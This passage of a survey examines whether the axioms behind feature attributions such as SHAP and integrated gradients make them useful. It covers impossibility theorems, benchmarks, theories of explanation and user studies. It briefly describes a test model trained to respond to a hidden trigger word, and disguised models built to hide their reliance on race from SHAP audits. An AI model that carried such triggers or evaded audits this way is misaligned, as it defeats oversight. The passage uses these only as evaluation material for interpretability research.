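Some researchers now treat the path as a separate decision. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a given smooth path, only one rule meets their axioms. The rule multiplies the model's slope for an input by the speed at which that input is moving at each moment, then adds up these products along the path. With a straight path, this is integrated gradients. Besides completeness, linearity and dummy, they assume that an input's share depends only on those products, and that a model can be found that isolates the products of any one input. The assumption that the share depends only on the products is already close to the conclusion, but it is easier to defend than proportionality because it only says what it means to credit an input along a given path.

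The theorem doesn't determine which path to use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes one that follows known causal links between the inputs. It keeps completeness, linearity and symmetry but gives up one of the usual axioms. Zhang and colleagues instead use a generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images. Of all the ways to do this, they aim for the one with the lowest average squared speed, and they present it as a principled option without claiming that it is better than every other path. In the ideal case, each image's path is again a straight line, but it starts from a noise image matched to that image. The method is then integrated gradients with a different baseline, and the axioms don't determine the baseline.

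## Whether the attributions answer questions about the model

People can judge attributions by using them as well as by examining the axioms. If the axioms give a reason to trust an attribution, that attribution should help people answer questions about the model, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

Kumar and colleagues give an example where an attribution doesn't show how changing an input would change the output. A model with one input computes f = 2 − (x − 1)², and across the data x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so completeness assigns the whole difference of +2 to x. Seeing a positive attribution for an above-average x, this person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, and raising x to 2 would lower the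 score to 1.

The +2 is correct as a comparison with the average score, and any complete method would give it. Choosing a more useful comparison doesn't solve the problem when there are several inputs. Suppose a rejected applicant compares themselves with someone who got the loan. The effect of matching that person's income, with everything else unchanged, is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

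### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure can happen at any input if the model is flexible enough. The paper treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions φ(f) and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability h that depends on them.

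Let F₀ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true. Two numbers measure the quality of the test:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) for any f in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(f)) for any f in F₁

Specificity is the chance of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting a false one, each for the least favourable model. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin scores 1/2 on both, and someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. Guessing therefore always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that a complete and linear method can't do better, however the user reads its results:

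specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

"Complete" has its usual meaning here, except that the baseline may be a set of examples, in which case the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over that set. "Linear" is weaker than the usual axiom. It applies only to models that are sums of functions of one input each, f = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and requires each input to get the same attribution as if its own function were the whole model. This condition follows from additivity, dummy and completeness together. Integrated gradients and the version of SHAP that KernelSHAP estimates meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional game but leave the proof to later work.

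The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie more than δ away, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that behave in any way the user might ask about near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second assumption because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

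The proof leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it further away. Suppose three lenders each score an applicant with a model that uses only income. The applicant's income is 10, the baseline is 0, and each score is linear between the incomes shown.

| | Score at 0 | Score at 9 | Score at 10 | Score at 11 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
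| Model B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model C | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −3 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the attribution is 3 for both models. Model C gives the same scores as model A for every income from 9 to 11, yet its attribution is −3.

A user who sees only the attribution of 3 must treat models A and B alike. If the user rejects "the score rises" with probability h, specificity is at most 1 − h because of model A, and sensitivity is at most h because of model B. Their sum is therefore at most 1. The general proof constructs such a pair of models for any two behaviours near the input by changing the slopes of the lines outside that range until both models have the same attribution.

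In this example, completeness and dummy determine the attribution without additivity, because income is the only feature the models use. Giving up completeness doesn't necessarily help, since a method that replaces income with its baseline value and records the change in the score also gives 3 for both models. These methods all fail because they compare the applicant with someone who has no income, while the question is about a small raise.

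The gradient does distinguish the models, since it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a test using the gradient can be perfect if the changes are small enough, but in their proof they choose the size of the change separately for each model. If the user fixes the size in advance, a flexible model can be flat at the input and steep right beside it, and then the gradient is misleading too.

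### How often the sign misleads

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like these. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an attribution has the wrong sign, meaning a different sign from the slope, for a simple class of models. These are f = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the input x = 1, the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time if the n-th powers of the baseline values average between 1/2 and 1.

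For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, so the slope at x = 1 is +1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the average output is 0.75. The output at x = 1 is 0, so the attribution is −0.75, even though raising x would raise the output.

The proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, but the published statement omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, for example, the signs would differ for only about 1 percent of the models, because an attribution that compares x = 1 with x = 0.9 is close to a slope.

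Calculations with random polynomials can't establish what happens in trained networks, so the researchers also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothes and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and drew 20 test examples.

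In the recourse task, the user has to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and in the spurious-features task, whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature. The researchers found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and running the network at 20 points. They counted the output as unusually sensitive if it varied more than it did in 80 percent of comparison cases. The recourse test used the signed attribution, and the spurious-features test used its absolute value. They tried 40 cut-offs in each test.

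SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The comparison included three methods that examine the network only near the input: the gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at slightly altered copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs nearby. On the tabular data, these three sometimes did much better than guessing, but they also failed in many cases. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than zero, but nobody could have known that in advance. On the images, every method was near chance.

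The image results are weak evidence against the axioms, since methods that don't satisfy them did no better. Each feature was also a single pixel, whereas the SHAP program for images blocks out whole groups of pixels. The results on tabular data are more informative, because simpler methods could sometimes answer questions that SHAP and integrated gradients couldn't answer about the same networks.

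Defenders can reply that these methods were not meant to predict small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the gradient because it gives x no credit on the flat part of their example function. In the spurious-feature task, the gradient's zero would be the right answer, and the attribution of 1 from integrated gradients would be wrong.

This is a good defence of the methods, but not of how people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses SHAP or integrated gradients to decide which features to adjust for in order to make outcomes fairer. They also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem requires features that can take many values, so it doesn't strictly cover that study if each criterion is either applied or not. But the conclusion is still unsafe, because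 a criterion's effects can cancel out, as the effects of "heartwarming" did in the film review.

### Choosing features for a model

Developers also use Shapley values to decide which features a model should keep. They score each subset of features by some measure of how well a model works with only those features, and often keep the features with the highest Shapley values. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) describes a case where this procedure picks the wrong pair of features.

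| Features in the model | Quality |
|---|---|
| None, or only feature 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2, feature 3, or both | 7 |
| Feature 1 with feature 2, feature 3, or both | 10 |

In a model with three features, features 2 and 3 might carry the same information, so that the model's quality is 7 with either or both of them. Adding feature 1 raises the quality to 10, but feature 1 adds nothing on its own. It comes first in a third of the orders and adds 3 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 2, while features 2 and 3 get 4 each. A developer who keeps the two highest-ranking features gets a quality of 7, although feature 1 with either of the others would give 10. Symmetry gives features 2 and 3 equal credit, but the developer needs only one of them.

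Another of their examples is a taxi ride shared by three people who live along one route. A ride costs 3 to the nearest home, 7 to the next and 10 to the furthest. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, a sensible way to split the fare, as with the lake pipe. The same numbers could instead measure the quality of models with three features. Feature 3 reaches 10 by itself, so the other two are useless to the developer, but they still get Shapley values of 1 and 3.

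Completeness can also be a problem here. Some measures of quality subtract a penalty for each extra feature, so a model with all the features may score lower than one with a few. The Shapley values then divide up the score of a model that the developer doesn't want.

Fryer and colleagues also simulated data where the best choice of features was known. The outcome was the sum of three features plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, was the sum of the same three features plus separate noise. Z adds no information about the outcome once the three features are known. But Z alone explains 56 percent of the variation in the outcome, while each of the others alone explains 25 percent. With explained variation as the value function, Z gets a Shapley value of 0.26 and the others get 0.16 each. Ranking the features by average absolute SHAP value also put Z first.

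A third method, SAGE, correctly ranked Z last, giving it a value of 1 and each of the other features 4. SAGE also computes Shapley values, but its value function measures how much each set of features reduces the error of a model already trained on all the features. It also gave the right order in a second simulation, but failed in one modelled on the table above. All of these methods satisfy the same axioms, so the axioms can't explain why SAGE did better. Fryer and colleagues warn that praising the axioms in general terms invites "magical thinking" about what they guarantee.

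### Irrelevant features that rank high

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical analysis of the model. It calls a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any of its features were removed.

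Their main example is a decision tree with four features, each on or off. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise. In the input being explained, every feature is off, so the output is 0. Switching on any one of features 2, 3 and 4 would change the output to 1, but switching on feature 1 would change nothing. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees an output of 0, and all three are needed for that guarantee, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

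The value function averages the output over all combinations of the absent features. Feature 1, which is irrelevant, then gets the largest Shapley value of the four features, 0.172, and each of the others gets −0.120.

This value is a sensible measure of how much learning that feature 1 is off changes the expected output. The tree never outputs 1 when feature 1 is on, so learning that it is off raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. But someone who used the attributions to find out what would change this particular prediction would look first at the only feature that can't change it alone.

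Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature outranked all the others, as in the example. The counts in the paper imply that these two problems affected at most 10 percent and 0.2 percent of individual predictions. Few of these functions resemble anything a developer would train a model to compute, so the rates for real classifiers could be quite different.

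The 2023 paper concluded that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025), the same researchers and Olivier Létoffé instead blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. In their new game, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that a feature's Shapley value in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the tree above, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

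They illustrate the change with a model of two features that outputs a number. If x₁ = 1, the output is always 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The input is (1, 1).

| | Average output | New value function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 3/4 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 5/4 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of x₁* | 0 | 1 |
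| *Shapley value of x₂* | 1/4 | 0 |

With average outputs, x₁ gets no credit because its two marginal contributions, 1/4 and −1/4, cancel. In the new game, x₁ gets all the credit. For models with numerical outputs, the user can also set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. The paper sets it at 0.5, but an output of 3/2 would then count as unchanged, which would contradict the paper's analysis of the example. Any smaller tolerance gives the values shown. A fixed baseline does not solve the original problem. If the model outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise, baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ for the same input.

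The new values are hard to compute, even for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary SHAP values a program can find quickly. The researchers therefore offer a faster version, in which the value of a subset is the proportion of matching inputs that get the same prediction. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the ordinary SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the faster version never did. But the faster version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, this version changes at most the signs of the Shapley values, so it would still rank feature 1 first in the four-feature tree.

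Both the original game and its replacement satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms neither caused nor prevented the misleading ranking. The replacement also changes what the axioms mean. In the new game, the shares add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, so completeness no longer ties them to the prediction. Additivity still holds for sums of games but not for sums of models, because the features that guarantee one model's output needn't guarantee the output of an ensemble that includes it. The new values are trustworthy because the value function measures relevance directly.

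### Tests with known answers

Recent benchmarks use models or data whose workings the researchers control, so they know which inputs matter. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand for *XAI-Units*, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared the attributions with known correct values. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

| | Weighted sum | Inputs that cancel others | Inputs that interact | Logical AND | Logical OR |
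|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |

Every method is right about the weighted sum, but this doesn't count in favor of the axioms, because the formulas coincide there. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the same agreement between SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method only to check that the code works. The methods can diverge once the model contains ReLUs.

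In the other columns, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values mostly do well. This is the best evidence for axiomatic methods in these tests. Integrated gradients has no error on AND and OR, where input times gradient does worse. But KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, has the largest error in three of the four columns, so a user who chooses a program because of the axioms can still get a poor estimate of the values that satisfy them.

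The answer key also favours some methods. Lee and colleagues derived it by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so methods that use the same baseline have an advantage. When inputs act jointly, dividing their effect requires a convention, and a method's error then depends partly on whether it follows the same convention as the key.

Their test on a language model avoids this problem. They trained a small version of Llama to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so the correct explanation is the trigger word alone. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, replacing one word at a time with a blank put all of the attribution on the trigger (1.00). Sampled Shapley values put 0.67 of it there, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fails because the points on the straight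 line between two tokens have no meaning. The word-replacement method scored highest even though, unlike integrated gradients, it doesn't satisfy completeness in general.

On images with a shape in front of a textured background, integrated gradients had no clear advantage either. For one type of network, 95 percent of its attribution fell on the shape, against 96 percent for input times gradient. For another type, the figures were 68 and 71 percent.

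The known answer used to test an attribution depends on the question. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's output. They test nine methods, including integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, against the model's behaviour, and report significant limitations in current techniques. For images of artificial birds, they measure the importance of a wing or a beak by removing it and recording the change in output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. For tables, they instead lower a feature by one step out of a hundred. A method could do well on the birds and badly on the tables simply because one test removes a feature and the other changes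 it slightly.

The same distinction explains a dispute about suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the correct label but help a model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus background noise and x₂ is the noise alone. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) treats it as an error when popular attribution methods credit such variables, which they do even in linear models. It also cites tests in which attribution methods sometimes located the shapes in images less accurately than edge detectors, which ignore the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same kind of images, where smoothing the background noise links it to the pixels of the shape.

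Crediting x₂ is a mistake if the user wants to know where the signal is. An explanation of what the model uses, however, should give x₂ nonzero credit, because changing x₂ changes the output. The dummy axiom doesn't determine which of the two the user wants to know, and it doesn't apply to x₂ anyway, because the model uses x₂.

Some benchmarks remove the properties that the axioms are meant to guarantee. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and input times gradient after dropping the signs and rescaling each list of attributions to add up to 1. Every list then has the same total, so completeness can't give any method an advantage.

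### Whether the axioms are at fault

In the lenders' example, a baseline income of 9 would have given attributions with the right signs, 1 for model A and −1 for model B. But the choice of baseline is only part of the problem, because completeness requires a baseline in the first place. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring completeness without one leads to a contradiction. The user therefore has to choose a baseline that fits the question.

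Different models can share the same list of one number per input, so perhaps any such list would fail. The impossibility theorem is stronger than that, because the models can differ in exactly the respect the user asks about. Still, some limits on attributions don't depend on rules for sharing costs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change smoothly with the input can fail to show how to get a better decision near points where the best direction switches. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if equally good models rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to all of the models.

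Users can answer many questions without an attribution by running the model on the relevant cases. One run at an income of 11 shows what that raise would do to the applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials it takes to answer a harder question, whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 trials detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this approach soon becomes impractical for larger parts of an image.

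## What people ask of an explanation, and axioms written for that purpose

Philosophers and psychologists who study explanation usually begin with what somebody wants to know. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", a good answer is that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet. Each version of the question compares the same event with a different alternative that did not happen, called the foil. Kumar and colleagues rely on a 2019 survey by Miller, who found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another.

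### The baseline as a foil

Merrick and Taly use this idea to defend Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, they treat an attribution as the answer to "why f(x) rather than f(baseline)?" and want the person asking to choose the baseline, so the baseline no longer has to represent the absence of features. For example, a student who wants to know why a program gave an essay a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay the program graded.

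The choice of comparison group can change the answer considerably. One of their models estimated a 0.28 chance that a high-income borrower would default, which was high enough for the lender to reject the application. They compared this borrower with all applicants, and then only with those the lender would accept.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
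| *Average score of the comparison group* | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last three features seem to have nothing to do with the rejection in the first comparison, but in the second they account for 0.07 of the 0.23 difference.

This reading gives two of the axioms a purpose unrelated to fairness. Completeness makes the shares add up to the difference the person asked about. With a single baseline, dummy gives zero to any feature that has the same value in both cases, and such a feature can't explain why the cases differ. But the student may be satisfied to hear that the essay has no references, without being told how many of the missing marks each feature accounts for. The reading also doesn't support symmetry or additivity.

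Kumar and colleagues object that SHAP usually compares a prediction with the model's average output, which may not be what anyone expected. If a classifier outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 30 percent of applicants, the average is 0.3, which no applicant ever gets. Watson and Floridi, in a different paper with the same title, *The Explanation Game*, complain that SHAP doesn't let users choose the comparison and implies that ordinary results need no explanation. Someone with an average credit score may still wonder why it isn't better, and completeness only ensures that this person's shares add up to zero. The KernelSHAP program does let users supply the comparison cases, so the complaint applies more to common practice than to the formula.

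Averaging over many foils can also hide a feature that matters in most of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The time of day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals, against 47 for the temperature. Yet when they compared that hour with other hours individually, the time of day had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60 percent of the comparisons. Its positive and negative attributions had cancelled in the average. Additivity guarantees that the average of the separate attributions is the correct attribution for the averaged game, but not that this average is useful. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping comparisons with similar attributions, and they conclude that axioms "do not inherently guarantee relevant explanations".

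Attributions can't address some foils. Räz points out that a person may want to know why the lender used this model and not another. An attribution can't explain that choice, because it uses the same model for both the input and the baseline. Räz also doubts that every explanation needs a foil, since a full description of a very simple model explains its output without one.

### Which causes to mention

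People also leave most causes out of an explanation. The Shapley value instead averages over every order in which the inputs could join, and Kumar and colleagues object that each step in each order is a separate contrast, so the average mixes many questions together. Miller, following the philosopher Lipton, holds that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. The long-winged beetle described by Kumar and colleagues illustrates this view, since the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was.

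Mutation 1 gets its Shapley value of 1/6 from the one order in six where it arrives after the temperature and before mutation 2. That step compares two imaginary beetles without mutation 2, although the real beetle has it. A more specific question gets a clearer answer from the same formula:

| Compared with a beetle that has | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both mutations but the wrong temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
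| the right temperature but neither mutation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the wrong temperature and neither mutation | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

People prefer the explanation in the first row, so a well-chosen foil can make the selection. The objection applies to foils that differ from the real case in every respect, as in the last row. A black image or an empty text is nearly always such a foil.

Even in the last row, a method could give 1 to temperature and nothing to the mutations and still satisfy completeness, symmetry and dummy. One such method divides the total equally among the necessary inputs or, if there are none, among all inputs that aren't dummies. Only additivity, the axiom that economists doubted most, excludes this method and so prevents a method from singling out necessary causes.

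### What-if questions and the thing explained

Watson and Floridi expect a good explanation to help people answer what-if questions, such as whether a rejected applicant would have got the loan with more savings. None of the four axioms requires an explanation to do this, and the impossibility theorem showed that complete and linear methods can fail badly at it.

Much of the philosophical work on what-if questions concerns causes, but a model's inputs may not cause its output. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, they don't, because a trained model is a mathematical object and the electrical events in a particular computer only carry out its calculations. We can ask what the output would have been for a different input, so what-if reasoning still applies.

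The difficulty is that mathematical dependence can run in both directions. A program can start from a desired score and calculate the smallest change to an application that would produce it. But nobody would explain an applicant's income by the score the bank gave them. Buijsman's answer is that a model is also a set of instructions, and any computer following them needs the input before it can calculate the output.

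If the thing to explain is a function, dummy makes sense, and so does implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function depend on their inputs in the same way. But "with an income of 11, the score would have been 6" already explains how a function depends on its inputs, and it doesn't assign any input a share of the score. Buijsman also describes mathematical explanations that don't trace an output to its inputs at all. A theorem shows that, outside special cases, no model can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at once. This explains why a model that does well on one definition does badly on another, which no list of features could convey.

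Watson and Floridi distinguish between explaining a model to check it for bias and explaining it to discover something about the world, such as how a disease works. The dispute over credit for unused features arose from the same difference. Someone checking the model and a researcher looking for the causes of the disease would see the same SHAP chart, but the researcher has less use for the dummy axiom, because a measurement that the model ignores may still be relevant to the disease.

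Watson and Floridi also want explanations to be relevant to the decision their reader faces. In their example, a woman whom a bank has refused a loan is considering whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if the reason was race and −1 if it was wealth, and she thinks both equally likely. One explanation makes race 90 percent likely, and the other makes wealth 90 percent likely. After the first, suing has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. After the second, it is −0.4, which is worse than the 0 she gets by not suing. Watson and Floridi rate the explanation by race as more relevant because 4.4 is more than 0. That seems wrong, because she would have sued without either explanation, with an expected value of 2, and only the explanation by wealth changes her decision. They are right, though, that relevance depends on what the reader might do, and no axiom about players and shares mentions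 the reader.

### What people make of the numbers

Räz argues that an explanation needs some basis in fact and a form that people can grasp. The evidence from human studies of SHAP is mostly about whether people can grasp its explanations, and it starts with the paper that introduced the method.

Lundberg and Lee report that SHAP agrees with human intuition better than several earlier methods. They told people recruited online how a simple model worked and asked them to divide the credit for its output. One group of 30 heard about a sickness score that is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value is 1 for each. Another group of 52 heard about three men who together earn a dollar for every question the best of them answers correctly. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn 5 dollars, and the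 Shapley value gives them 3, 2 and 0. In both tests, the most common human answer was much closer to SHAP than to the other methods.

This supports the axioms as a description of how people divide credit. But the second test was about sharing money, so a rule for sharing money was likely to do well. Dubey's respondents had agreed in much the same way about runways. The participants also knew the model before they divided anything. People who need an explanation don't, so agreement about credit doesn't show that the shares would help them understand the model. A reader can't tell from the shares 3, 2 and 0 that the men's pay depends on the best score, just as a reader couldn't tell from the shares for "very good" that there was a joint effect.

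Kumar and colleagues cite studies that come closer to testing understanding. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP or another explanation tool, and surveyed 197. Few could describe the tools' charts accurately, but many trusted the tools too much and used them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues (2019) asked 159 participants to decide whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations, and found no significant difference in performance. This doesn't prove that SHAP never helps, but companies buy such tools for tasks like this one. In fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, managers decided that a model was useful as soon as its most important features matched their business intuitions.

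*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) separates three things that user studies measure: how well people do a task, whether they trust a model when they should, and whether they say they understand it. The survey describes a 2021 study of more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when those were wrong.

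Several recent studies measure what people say they understand. In the preliminary experiment in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople gave SHAP charts an average score of 1.55 for understandability. The score rose to 2.64 when a generic text accompanied the chart and to 3.28 when the text was written for the case. The attributions came from the same method each time, so the axioms do not explain the improvement. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) asks people which of two SHAP explanations they understood better. The researchers dropped a question about whether an explanation included only the most relevant variables, because participants had no way of knowing. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measures how usable and satisfying 20 people, half of them novices, find a program that includes KernelSHAP.

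*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked a group of experts about explanations under the European Union's data protection law. One called a SHAP chart "uninformative", and two thought such charts might mislead people. But some thought a customer could use one to contest a decision, because it shows "where to further inquire". This benefit is modest but useful, and it doesn't require the customer to know what a Shapley value is.

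*Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses a more objective test, which covers both SHAP and integrated gradients. Participants see three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five images, and have to pick the most accurate one from the explanations alone. However, the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. Participants can therefore succeed by picking the classifier whose heat maps look most sensible, the same habit that led the managers to approve a model too quickly.

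To test an axiom in this way, researchers would have to change one property of the attributions, such as whether they add up, while keeping the charts and the task the same. Comparing SHAP with no explanation, or with a better-written one, can't isolate the effect of one property.

### Axioms for sufficient reasons

Some researchers have written new axioms for explanations instead of borrowing them. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) starts from minimal sufficient reasons, the kind of sets that Marques-Silva and Huang used to define relevance. Each is a set of features that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

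In their example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all the conditions has three minimal sufficient reasons: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Giving the applicant just one of them would hide the others, but a complicated model may have too many to list. Biradar and colleagues therefore offer three ways to turn the reasons into one score per feature. The Holler-Packel index is the number of reasons that include the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts these reasons, but a reason with two features counts as half for each. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that includes the feature. The last row of the table gives baseline Shapley values for comparison, using a baseline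 that meets none of the conditions.

| | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Baseline Shapley* | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

If age also belonged to a second reason with two features, its Deegan-Packel index would be 1 and its responsibility would still be 1/2.

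All three indices satisfy symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom, in which a feature that belongs to no minimal reason gets zero. A monotonicity axiom replaces additivity. For the first two indices, it means that a feature's score can't fall if the feature keeps all its reasons and perhaps gains some, so a feature with the same reasons in two cases must get the same score in both.

This rules out the familiar completeness requirement that the scores always add up to 1. If a high credit score is the only sufficient reason for approval, it must get 1. If a large bank balance is also sufficient, the credit score still has exactly the same reason, so it still gets 1. By symmetry the bank balance gets 1 as well, which makes the total 2. This impossibility, which Biradar and colleagues call somewhat surprising, fits the way people think about reasons. A second sufficient reason doesn't make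 the first any less sufficient, whereas another passenger in a shared taxi lowers everyone else's fare.

The Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices replace completeness with other totals. The Deegan-Packel scores must add up to the number of reasons, and the Holler-Packel scores to the number of reasons that include each feature, summed over the features. The two indices otherwise satisfy the same axioms, so they differ only in the required total. But the Holler-Packel total is just the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so requiring it is hardly an independent argument for that index.

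In experiments, the new indices were much better than SHAP at exposing the kind of disguised model that Slack's team built. One such model predicted risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida, relying on race in nearly every case and on two invented features for unusual inputs. SHAP ranked race first for 42 percent of the defendants, compared with 87 percent for both the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices and 95 percent for responsibility. However, responsibility also ranked each invented feature first, or tied for first, for about 61 percent of defendants. The first two indices did equally well, so the improvement seems to come from the sufficient reasons and not from the axioms for combining them.

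The objection about claims and bills doesn't apply to these axioms, and a sufficient reason supports one sort of what-if reasoning. For example, if the credit score stays the same, the applicant will be approved even if the bank balance falls to zero. The scores leave out some of this information. A responsibility of 1/2 shows that age forms a sufficient reason with one other feature, but not that this feature is purpose. A sufficient reason also has to hold for combinations of features that never occur in real data, and finding all the sufficient reasons is impractical for many common models.

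### Axioms for influence in data

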